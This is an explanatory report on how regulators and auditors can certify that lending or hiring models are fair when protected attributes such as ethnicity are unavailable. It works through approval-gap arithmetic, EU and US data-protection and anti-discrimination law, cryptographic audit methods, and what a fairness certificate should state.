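# Certifying that a model is fair when the regulator cannot see protected attributes

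## Checking fairness when group membership is hidden

Banks, employers and advertising platforms use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, gets an interview or sees an advertisement. Discrimination law restricts unequal treatment by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, known as protected attributes. Checking whether a model treats groups fairly usually requires comparing its decisions across them, but the body doing the checking often has no record of who belongs to which group. Researchers in statistics and cryptography have developed several ways to make the comparison anyway, and a regulator who wants to use one needs to know the assumptions behind each.

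The check involves four parties. The provider is the organisation that builds or runs the model. The people judged are its loan applicants, job candidates or users. The regulator is the public body that sets or enforces the fairness standard. The auditor carries out the check, and is either the regulator or someone acting for it. In *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018), a paper on checking models against encrypted attributes, the regulator is also the auditor. The paper describes a hypothetical law that requires the provider to show that its model is fair before releasing it to the public, and assumes that the regulator has no reason to collude with the provider.

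The provider would end up with a fairness certificate, a statement that an identified model met a specified fairness threshold on specified data, backed by a stated procedure. The regulator can use the certificate to decide whether to allow the model's release, and the provider can be accountable for the model without publishing it. The certificate can also help people affected by the model's decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a woman who is refused a mortgage and asks the regulator to verify that the certified model would also have rejected her application.

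### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. For example, a lender might mark down an application because of the applicant's ethnicity.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, can happen without anyone considering ethnicity. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers employment, education, housing and other goods and services offered to the public. Under the directive, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, American guidance on credit from 2012, has a similar exception for a legitimate business need that the lender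 could not reasonably meet as well with a less unequal policy. A difference between groups can therefore support a claim of discrimination but does not settle it. The directive's preamble says that national rules may let claimants use statistical evidence to establish indirect discrimination.

The obvious way for a provider to avoid direct discrimination is never to ask about the protected attribute, but somebody has to examine that attribute to detect indirect discrimination, as Kilbertus and colleagues point out. Leaving the attribute out of the model does not prevent indirect discrimination, because the model can often infer it from other data. In their example, a car insurer uses a device that records how, where and when someone drives. The record is so detailed that it may serve as a proxy for a protected attribute the insurer never requested.

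Geography can do the same thing with far less data. Kilbertus (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, recalls that when Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, the service left out predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities. Kilbertus warns that outsiders often do not know whether machine learning played any part in such cases, but a list of ZIP codes is enough to exclude people this way without it.

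Whether American lenders can be liable for indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer credit, issued a rule on April 22, 2026 that removed the "effects test" from its credit discrimination regulation. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil society organisations sued over the change on October 29.

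Employment law is also unsettled. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the government's existing interpretation of disparate impact in hiring unconstitutional. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) replies that the opinion does not change the law, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts unequal outcomes as possible evidence of hidden intent, so someone has to measure them on either view.

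### The approval gap and the four-fifths ratio

The auditor starts from the audit set, the records on which it measures the model's fairness. It splits them by group and counts the favourable decisions in each. Two numbers summarise the result:

- approval gap = the higher group's approval rate − the lower group's approval rate
- four-fifths ratio = the lower group's approval rate ÷ the higher group's approval rate

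The technical literature calls the first of these the demographic parity gap. Kilbertus and colleagues use the second in a general form, the "p%-rule", under which the ratio must reach p/100 for whatever p the regulator chooses. (Other measures compare how often the model is wrong about each group.)

Suppose a lender's model has no information about group membership. It approves 70% of applicants in district X and 40% in district Y, and within each district it approves both groups at the same rate. But 80% of applicants from group A live in X, compared with 30% of those from group B. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the model approves 640 from group A and 490 from group B.

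| | District X | District Y | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 560 of 800 approved | 80 of 200 approved | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |
| Group B | 210 of 300 approved | 280 of 700 approved | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

The approval gap is 15 percentage points and the four-fifths ratio is 49 ÷ 64, or 0.77. If the regulator has set its threshold at 0.8, the model fails.

The gap is also the product of two differences. The groups differ by 50 percentage points in the share of their members who live in X, and the districts differ by 30 points in their approval rates, so the gap is half of 30, or 15 points. If the same share of each group lived in X, the same model would have no gap. Deleting the district from the model's inputs may not help much if the remaining inputs track it closely.

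In practice, the lender has no group labels. It knows only that it approved 770 of 1,100 applicants from X and 360 of 900 from Y. Even if the auditor knew that the groups were equal in size and had the same approval rate within each district, these records would be consistent with very different gaps. There would be no gap if 550 members of each group lived in X. If all of A lived in X, the gap would be 27 points in A's favour, with B's approval rate 0.61 times A's. If all of B lived in X, the gap would be 27 points in B's favour. The records alone cannot narrow that range, so the auditor needs some information about who belongs to which group.

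The figure of 0.8 comes from American guidelines for employers that date from 1978. Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The figure is convenient for assessing lenders, but it was developed for hiring. The guidelines may not last, as the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

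The EEOC never intended the rule to be a strict cutoff. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has made the pool of candidates unusual.

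The lender example shows why small numbers matter. Suppose the audit set held only 20 people from each group, and the model approved 13 of one and 10 of the other. The ratio is again 0.77, but the standard error of the gap in approval rates, the typical size of its chance fluctuation, is about 15 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 1,000 people in each group and the same approval rates, the standard error drops to about 2 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

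The two measures can also give different results. If the lender raises its approval rate in district Y from 40% to 45%, group A's rate becomes 65% and group B's 52.5%. The ratio is now 0.81, so the model passes despite a 12.5-point gap. A lender that approved 95% of one group and 80% of the other would also pass, with a ratio of 0.84, even though it has the same 15-point gap as the original model, which failed. A certificate that reports only "passed" hides this difference, so it must also state the measure and threshold used.

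### What each side wants to keep secret

The arithmetic would be trivial if everyone handed everything to the auditor. They have reasons not to.

A person's protected attribute is the most obvious thing to keep secret. Applicants may reasonably fear that a lender who learns their ethnicity will use it against them, and Kilbertus and colleagues add that even an honest provider can suffer a data breach. Laws also limit the collection and sharing of such data.

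The provider's model is also secret, usually for commercial reasons. An auditor can test it without seeing inside by submitting applications and recording the decisions. However, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes how such queries can expose a model to extraction, where someone uses the answers to build a working copy. Limiting the queries reduces this risk but leaves the auditor with less evidence. Secrecy can also help a provider cheat, and the same paper considers one that manipulates the model's behaviour during the audit to make unfairness harder to detect.

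The provider also holds other data, such as incomes, addresses and repayment histories. These get less attention, and methods that guard the protected attribute closely may protect them only loosely. In the certification procedure that Kilbertus and colleagues propose, only the applicant reads the attribute and only the provider reads the model, but the regulator reads the rest of each applicant's data. A regulator told that a method "preserves privacy" should ask what it keeps secret and from whom.

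### Four ways the attribute can be missing

"The regulator cannot see the attribute" describes several quite different predicaments, and a method that solves one can be useless in another.

**The attribute was never collected.** The lender's application form doesn't ask about group membership, so the lender has no such data to encrypt or release. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers a bank that holds its customers' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity, and a separate public dataset that holds occupations and ethnicity but not savings. An outside audit agency needs to know how often each combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity occurs, which neither dataset contains. Occupation appears in both, so it partially links them. The agency's conclusions about the model are therefore estimates or ranges of possible values, and they depend on how well the public dataset represents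 the people the bank judges.

**The provider holds the attribute but may not pass it on.** Employers are the closest example. The EEOC's guidelines tell them to keep records of selection outcomes by sex, race and ethnic group, make those records available for inspection, and guard against their misuse. If an employer keeps no such records and a group is underrepresented in the job, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. Federal inspectors can therefore see the records, but an auditor without their powers may not have the right to see them. The auditor doesn't need to estimate the gap, since the employer can quickly calculate it exactly. But the auditor does need some reason to believe the result, because the employer is assessing itself.

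**A third party holds the attribute.** This might be a statistical office that already has the information, or a body set up for the purpose. In 2017, Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed using a trusted third party. Kilbertus and colleagues think the idea may work well in some cases but raise two objections. People must disclose their attributes to the third party, and may worry about hackers even if they trust the institution. The provider must also disclose its model, which it may refuse to do. The first objection seems stronger, because a provider could avoid the second by sending the third party its decisions instead of its model, although the third party would then have to trust that the decisions came from the model under review.

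Kilbertus and colleagues designed their procedure for the case where only the individuals know their group. Applicants supply the attribute in encrypted form, and neither the provider nor the regulator can read it. An attribute that nobody collected also fits this case if someone can still ask the applicants, since they generally know their own group. But past applicants may be out of reach, the law may restrict the question, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. If group B's rejected applicants are the least willing to answer, the measured gap will be too small however good the encryption is.

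The table matches these cases with the methods that suit them, and gives the main thing each combination leaves to trust.

| Where the attribute is | Methods that suit | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Estimating it from a proxy, meaning other information such as surname and address | The accuracy of the estimates for the people in the audit set |
| With the provider | A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data; published rates with added random noise; secure hardware, a processor area that runs code its owner cannot inspect | That the provider used its genuine records |
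| With a third party | A check by the third party itself; secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which parties combine secret inputs and learn only the result; secure hardware | That the third party's records are right, and that it does not pool its data with the provider |
| With the individuals | MPC on encrypted answers; random noise that each person adds before answering | That enough people answer, and answer truthfully |

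The lender in the example starts in the top row. If it can reach its applicants and persuade them to answer, it moves to the bottom row. Its regulator then needs to consider which applicants replied instead of how accurately surnames and addresses indicate group membership.

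## What the law lets companies and regulators collect and share

The law determines whether a lender can ask applicants which group they belong to and whether it can share the answers with an auditor. The rules vary by characteristic, by country and, in the United States, by type of loan. European law restricts this data mainly to protect privacy, while American credit law limits when lenders can ask for it in order to prevent discrimination, on the theory that a lender cannot misuse information it does not have.

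### The European ban on sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. Processing covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including collecting and storing it. Article 9 of the GDPR sets out the categories, and *Article 4a*, an annotated legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists them: race and ethnicity, political views, religion and philosophical belief, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

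Sex and age are not special categories under Article 9 of the GDPR, so a lender that wants to compare approval rates for men and women doesn't need an exception to that article. It still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that the applicants' interests do not outweigh. For comparisons by age, it probably has dates of birth on file already. The legal difficulty is mostly with ethnicity, religion, disability (which counts as health data) and sexual orientation.

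The ordinary grounds may soon become easier to meet. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, approved a text that would generally let companies claim a legitimate interest when they process personal data "in the context of AI", according to noyb's *AI* (2026), a hostile account by a privacy campaign group. That could help with tests for bias by sex and age, but a legitimate interest does not lift the Article 9 ban. The change was still going through the legislative process in late October (Fazlioglu, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

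Estimating the attribute may not avoid the ban. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) points out that processing which "reveals" a special category can fall under Article 9 even if nobody records the category. The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners, which can reveal an official's sexual orientation. A lender that estimates each applicant's ethnicity from a surname and address may therefore be creating data it was not allowed to collect.

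Two of Article 9's ten exceptions matter most for fairness testing: the person's explicit consent and substantial public interest. An organisation can rely on the second only if an EU or national law provides for it.

Consent must be freely given, which is hard to achieve in hiring. In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider an employer whose AI system unintentionally rejects applicants of a certain ethnicity. To detect this, the employer would have to ask applicants for their ethnicity while deciding whether to hire them. Applicants may suspect that refusing will count against them, and they have no way to check. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers consent problematic at work because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers. *Software Doping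 Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) likewise concludes that recruiters can probably meet the conditions of Article 9 of the GDPR only rarely.

A loan applicant is in a slightly better position, since there are other lenders. The lender could also reduce the pressure to consent by asking after it has made its decision. But rejected applicants would then have little reason to reply, and anyone who did consent could withdraw their consent later.

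### The exception for bias testing

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, supplied the missing legal basis, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and an organisation that uses one a "deployer". A lender that bought its model from a software company is a deployer, so Article 10(5) does not cover it.

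The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a broader Article 4a, in force since July 27, 2026. Its preamble describes the detection and correction of bias as a substantial public interest, which ties the article to the GDPR exception. A provider may use special-category data for this purpose only "exceptionally", only as far as strictly necessary, and only if it meets all six of these conditions:

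- **(a) Other data would not work.** The lender must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with anything else, including synthetic or anonymised data. This could be demanding. The approval gap needs only four numbers, the applicants and approvals in each group, so if a third party could supply those totals anonymously, the lender might have no case for holding named records. Correcting the model usually takes more detail.
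- **(b) Technical protection.** The lender must limit re-use of the data by technical means and apply "state-of-the-art" security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. As encrypted computation gets cheaper, a regulator could reasonably expect more of it.
- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the lender must document their access. In practice the staff who decide on loans should not be among them.
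- **(d) No other parties.** The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
- **(e) Deletion.** The lender must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects applicants, but a regulator who wants to repeat the calculation a year later may find nothing to repeat it on.
- **(f) Written reasons.** The lender's records must explain why it needed the data and why other data could not do the job. They may be the main evidence left after deletion.

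Unlike Article 10(5), Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the suspected bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

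Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for these two groups to look for bias. Article 10(2) does require developers of high-risk systems to do so, but the 2026 regulation postponed that duty to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Until then, developers may rely on Article 4a to prepare. A lender that built its own model will have to examine its data for bias from that date, while a lender that bought its model may test for bias but is not required to under Article 4a.

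The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, was looser, requiring only that the processing be "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*. They supported the extension in principle, reasoning that using sensitive data for testing carries risks for the people it describes, but that uncorrected bias may be a wider risk to everyone whose data the system later processes, and even to society. However, they asked for the strict-necessity standard back, and for concrete examples of lower-risk systems that would justify using such data. The lawmakers restored the standard and added the example of permits and licences.

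The authorities also wanted to limit the exception for lower-risk systems to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. The final text names the kinds of harm that count but sets no separate threshold of seriousness. The authorities warned that "may" was likely to cause legal uncertainty, and asked the lawmakers to state clearly whether they meant to extend the duty to look for bias. The lawmakers kept "may" but answered the question by adding the sentence that denies any obligation.

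The opinion also stresses that every other GDPR condition still applies and that data protection authorities have primary authority to supervise this processing. A lender could therefore satisfy its financial supervisor that the model is fair and still face action from the data protection authority over how it tested the model.

### Who counts as another party

Condition (d) is the most important for certification, because a certificate is worth more when someone other than the provider has done the checking.

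Under this wording, the lender may run the test itself. Since the condition applies only to special-category data, the lender may also give an auditor the model or the sex and age of its applicants, subject to the rest of the GDPR. It may publish approval rates by group if the groups are large enough that nobody can work out an individual's ethnicity from them. But the Act does not define "other parties", so it is unclear who may receive the special-category data.

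On a strict reading, it means everyone outside the organisation. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes a hypothetical European team that builds a recruitment system and shares sensitive data with overseas specialists in reducing bias. The paper concludes that the GDPR can permit this but the identical condition in Article 10(5) does not. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which contains a compliance checklist, lists auditors, vendors and cloud providers among the third parties that should not have access to the data. This seems too strict to be workable, because a lender that rents its servers would struggle to use the exception even if no audit were planned.

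A looser reading borrows the GDPR's definition of "third party", which excludes processors, the companies that handle data on someone else's instructions. This reading would allow a cloud company or an auditor working as the lender's contractor. The preamble to the original Act gives it some support, because it lets providers use outside firms that offer certified compliance services, including checks on data governance. However, the preamble also says that providers must still comply with the Act's data requirements, and lawmakers wrote "other parties" in condition (d) instead of using the GDPR's term.

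The looser reading also has a drawback for regulators. The lender could show its data to a consultant it had hired and instructed, but not to an independent auditor, whose opinion would carry more weight. The consultant is a processor because it follows the lender's instructions, while an auditor that decides for itself what to examine and why is a controller, and therefore a third party.

With secure multi-party computation (MPC), a lender can split each applicant's ethnicity into two random-looking numbers, called secret shares, and send one to each of two auditors. The auditors can then compute the approval gap together without either learning anyone's ethnicity. Arguably no other party has "accessed" the data, but the lender has arguably "transmitted" it in pieces, because combining the two shares restores the ethnicity.

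Analogous authority supports both sides. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in EDPS v Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data are not personal data for every recipient in all circumstances, and that this depends partly on whether the recipient can identify the person. This helps the argument that a single share is not personal data in the hands of an auditor who cannot obtain the other. But the court also assessed the sender's duty to inform people from the sender's point of view, and the lender knows who its applicants are. In its recommendations on exporting data outside Europe, the EDPB accepts splitting data between independent processors as an effective protection. However, it treats splitting as a way to make a transfer safe, and condition (d) prohibits even safe transfers.

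The objection is weaker if applicants split their own answers and send the shares directly, because the lender then transmits nothing. The organisations that receive the shares may still need a legal basis for processing them.

A third party that already holds the attribute, such as a statistical office, could avoid condition (d) by receiving the lender's decisions, matching them to its ethnicity records and returning only each group's approval rate. No special-category data would leave the office. But the office is neither provider nor deployer of the model, so Article 4a gives it no right to do the matching, and it would need another law that does. European rules on official statistics also generally restrict such records to statistical purposes, which may not include enforcement against a particular company. Van Bekkum's slides for a 2023 event, published by the French data protection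 authority, CNIL (2023), list a third party among the possible safeguards, with only the comment "complex".

The legal status of contracted auditors, secret shares and third-party holders is still unsettled. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board have been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, including on bias detection. *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026) reported in mid-2026 that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

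### What European authorities can demand

Public authorities have stronger rights than private auditors. Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of a high-risk system where their work requires it. They can inspect the data remotely, and can obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. For a bank, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

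Condition (d) probably does not block this access. Article 74 expressly grants it, and it would make little sense to let a provider refuse an inspection of its bias testing because the test data is confidential. The text of Article 4a makes no exception for inspectors, so this conclusion is an inference from how the articles fit together.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have less direct access. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, they ask the market surveillance authority for information or documentation "created or maintained" under the Act. That authority must provide it without undue delay and, where necessary, request it from the provider or deployer. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask for a technical test of the system.

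None of this helps much if the provider never recorded the attribute. Articles 74 and 77 give authorities access to existing data but do not require anyone to collect missing data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius note in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025, in Dutch) that organisations often do not know their applicants' ethnicity, and *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) suggests that the GDPR's ban is one reason. An authority with full access to the example lender's data would receive 2,000 records, each showing a district and a decision but not the applicant's group. The earlier arithmetic showed that such records cannot establish even which group the gap favours.

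The authority could get around part of the problem with a technical test, in which it runs the model on people whose ethnicity it knows. The results would apply to the lender's applicants only if the test group resembled them. The authority will also have to wait until December 2027, when the rules that classify credit models as high-risk begin to apply.

### American credit law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. This is almost the reverse of the European position on sex, which a European lender can record fairly freely. (American lenders may ask for an applicant's age, although the law limits how they can use it.)

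The Federal Reserve, which was then responsible for the regulation, considered lifting the ban for loans other than mortgages but decided against it in 2003. It worried that lenders might use the information to discriminate, and that voluntary collection would produce inconsistent data. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the resulting lack of data on race and sex limited regulators' ability to detect discrimination in lending other than mortgages.

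Mortgages are the main exception. When someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, Regulation B requires the lender to ask for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age for monitoring purposes. Applicants can decline, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record their ethnicity, race and sex based on appearance or surname. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, many lenders also report each mortgage application to the federal government, including the applicant's demographic group and the decision. A regulator can use those reports to calculate the gap in approval rates between groups without the lender's cooperation. The regulator has no comparable records for any car loans the same company makes.

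In 2010, Congress tried to extend this approach to small businesses through Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires lenders to collect data on applications from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses. Where feasible, lenders must also hide the answers about ownership from the staff who decide on the loan, so that the attribute is available for audits but not for lending decisions. The CFPB wrote detailed rules in 2023, proposed narrowing them in November 2025, and narrowed them in 2026. The proposal would have exempted lenders that make fewer than 1,000 small-business loans a year, rather than fewer than 100, and would have dropped several items, including loan prices and the reasons for refusals. Without those items, an auditor could still compare approval rates but would know much less about why they differed.

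For other loans, the lender's best option is the self-test. Regulation B lets a lender ask about race or sex to check its own compliance. The lender must tell applicants that answering is optional, why it is asking, and that the law bars it from discriminating based on their answers. The results are privileged, so government agencies and applicants generally cannot obtain them to use against the lender. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege.

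The privilege is a poor basis for a certificate. It covers only tests that produce new information, such as a survey of applicants, and not an analysis of existing loan files, so a lender that estimates race from the surnames in those files probably has no protection. A lender also loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results to a government agency or the public, and a fairness certificate would disclose them. Lenders also have less federal pressure to run these tests since the CFPB removed the effects test in 2026.

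### France and the United Kingdom

French law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin. The first article of the constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council relied on it to strike down a provision that would have made ethnic statistics easier to collect. The Council held that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data, but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Official commentary on the decision gives names, geographical origin and previous nationality as examples of objective data, and also allows questions about which group people feel they belong to. Recording someone's ethnic origin without their express consent is a criminal offence unless a law allows it.

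A French auditor would therefore usually compare applicants by nationality or by their parents' country of birth. This can reveal a good deal, but it misses discrimination against people whose families have been French for generations. It is unclear how the 2007 decision fits with Article 4a, which applies directly in France.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's general ban on processing sensitive personal data after it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 lists substantial public interests that justify an exception. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* counts 23, including "equality of opportunity or treatment". This ground lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor whether they treat groups equally. They may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and must stop using someone's data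 if that person objects in writing.

A British lender could therefore ask applicants about their ethnicity on a separate form, keep the answers away from the model and calculate the gap. The equality ground has no counterpart to condition (d), so ordinary data protection rules govern whether the lender can pass the answers to an outside auditor. The equality ground does not require the lender to ask, and applicants may leave the form blank.

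### Whether privacy law forbids fairness testing

Companies sometimes say they don't test for fairness because privacy law forbids them to hold the necessary data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius provide the strongest support for this claim. They argued in 2023, before the AI Act, that the GDPR in many circumstances prohibited using special-category data to test AI systems for discrimination, because consent was rarely valid and few national laws offered another basis.

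*Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains why a company needs data on protected attributes to check its system for discrimination. It uses the example of a Dutch education agency whose system relied on age, type of education and distance. Together, these can act as a proxy for ethnicity. To find out whether they do, someone has to try to predict ethnicity from them, which requires a set of people whose ethnicity is known.

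*Awareness in Practice*, a 2020 paper by Miranda Bogen, Aaron Rieke and Shazeda Ahmed, found that rules and practices in the United States are much less uniform. It compares employment, credit and health care. Some companies must collect sensitive attributes, some are prohibited from doing so, and others collect or estimate them although no law requires it. The main American prohibition, in Regulation B, is part of an anti-discrimination law, so a lender is wrong to blame privacy law for its lack of data on race.

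For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness at companies. Some had no access to personal data of any kind, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and test with it. Besides the law, they faced questions about how to define groups, how to obtain meaningful consent and whether a company should estimate people's race at all. The interviews suggest that changing the law would not remove every obstacle. However, a sample of 38 cannot show how common each obstacle is, and people who work on fairness probably come from companies that take it more seriously than most.

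The claim is therefore too broad. It was largely right about ethnicity in EU countries without their own equality-monitoring law, at least until Article 4a. But it is wrong about sex and age in the EU, and about mortgages and hiring in the United States, where companies are legally expected to keep the records.

IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, an article for privacy professionals, sets out the arguments for and against Europe creating this exception. The argument for it is that organisations have difficulty detecting and correcting discrimination if they cannot use sensitive data. The arguments against it are that merely storing people's ethnicity threatens their privacy, that any store of sensitive data can leak, and that organisations could use the exception as a pretext. The techniques for removing bias are also immature, so a company might collect the data, take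 those risks and still not have a fair model.

The last objection applies less to certification than to correction, because an auditor can usefully measure the approval gap even if nobody yet knows how to remove it. The worries about storage and misuse apply to both. They are strongest when the provider itself keeps a file of its applicants' ethnicity, yet that is the arrangement Article 4a most clearly permits. It is still unclear whether the law permits methods that would keep this information from the provider, such as secret shares or an independent holder.

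## What a fairness certificate states

A useful fairness certificate states the model, the fairness measure, the threshold, the groups, the population, the date and the margin of error. Leaving out any of these changes what the auditor has certified. "This model is fair" would therefore be a poor certificate, even if the lender had lawfully learned which groups its applicants belong to and an auditor had compared the groups' approval rates.

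| Part | What can happen if the certificate omits it |
|---|---|
| Model, including the cutoff score for approval | The lender retrains the model or raises the cutoff, and goes on using the old certificate. |
| Measure | The model passes a 20-point limit on the approval gap, which is 15 points, but its four-fifths ratio of 0.77 fails a limit of 0.8. |
| Threshold | "Passed" could mean a ratio of at least 0.8 or at least 0.7. The lender's model meets only the second. |
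| Groups | Another model approves 70% of men in A and women in B, but 50% of women in A and men in B. If the four groups are equally large, it approves 60% of A, of B, of men and of women, so separate checks by group and by sex find nothing. |
| Population | The auditor tests only applicants from district X, where both groups have the same approval rate, and finds no gap. |
| Date | The share of group B's applicants who live in X later falls from 30% to 10%. The gap grows from 15 points to 21, although the model is the same. |
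| Margin of error | Readers cannot tell whether a 15-point gap comes from 40 applicants or 40,000. |

Even specialists can apply a threshold to the wrong measure. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) treats the four-fifths rule as a maximum gap of 0.2 between approval rates. The lender would pass that test but fails the actual rule.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, comes close to this list. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, employers must publish the date of the audit, the date they began using the tool, the source of the data, and each category's headcount, selection rate and ratio. They must also publish the number of people whose category is unknown, which matters when many applicants decline to answer. The required disclosures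 don't include a pass mark or a margin of error, though a reader can work out the margin from the headcounts.

The population a certificate covers is easy to overlook. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), a system for proving fairness cryptographically, defines a pass as an approval gap no larger than a public threshold θ "relative to a dataset". It checks the gap on the provider's test data and again on real clients' applications, because a model can pass on one and fail on the other. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead bounds the largest gap in any population within a given distance of the audit set. This allows for modest changes in who applies, but somebody has to choose the distance.

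### Measures that depend on the outcome

To calculate the approval gap, the auditor needs to know each applicant's group and the decision they received. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that a lender could approve creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, and still pass if the percentages matched. They also object that even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail if the groups repaid at different rates.

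Two alternatives have been proposed. Ŷ = 1 means the model approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant repays or would have repaid.

- **Equal opportunity** requires the same approval rate among creditworthy applicants: P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = 1).
- **Equalised odds** requires that and also the same approval rate among applicants who would default: P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = 0).

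Both also require the true outcome, which the lender never learns for the people it rejects. Suppose the lender approved 245 of 500 applicants from group B, and 230 of them repaid. If 50 of the 255 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the model approved 82% of the group's creditworthy applicants. If 100 would have, it approved 70%, and the lender can't tell from its records which figure is right.

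*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if a lender leaves out rejected applicants, the equal-opportunity gap it measures is always zero, because everyone remaining was approved. The lender could instead predict whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions distort the measured gap, and the distortion grows with a group's rejection rate. It could also approve some people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, though some will not. In hiring, the missing outcome may not exist, because someone who never got the job has no job performance to measure.

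A certificate for one fairness measure is poor evidence about another. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained one model to give men and women equal rates of favourable predictions, and those rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Among people who did earn more than $50,000, which is the group that the equal opportunity measure compares, the rates differed by 32 points. With a limit of 5 points, the model passes on overall rates but fails on equal opportunity.

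Some fairness criteria cannot all be met at once. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, regardless of group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a calibrated score can be equally accurate for both groups, among people with the outcome and among those without it, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people with the outcome). Even meeting these criteria approximately requires one of those conditions to nearly hold.

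Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar conflict from one equation:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

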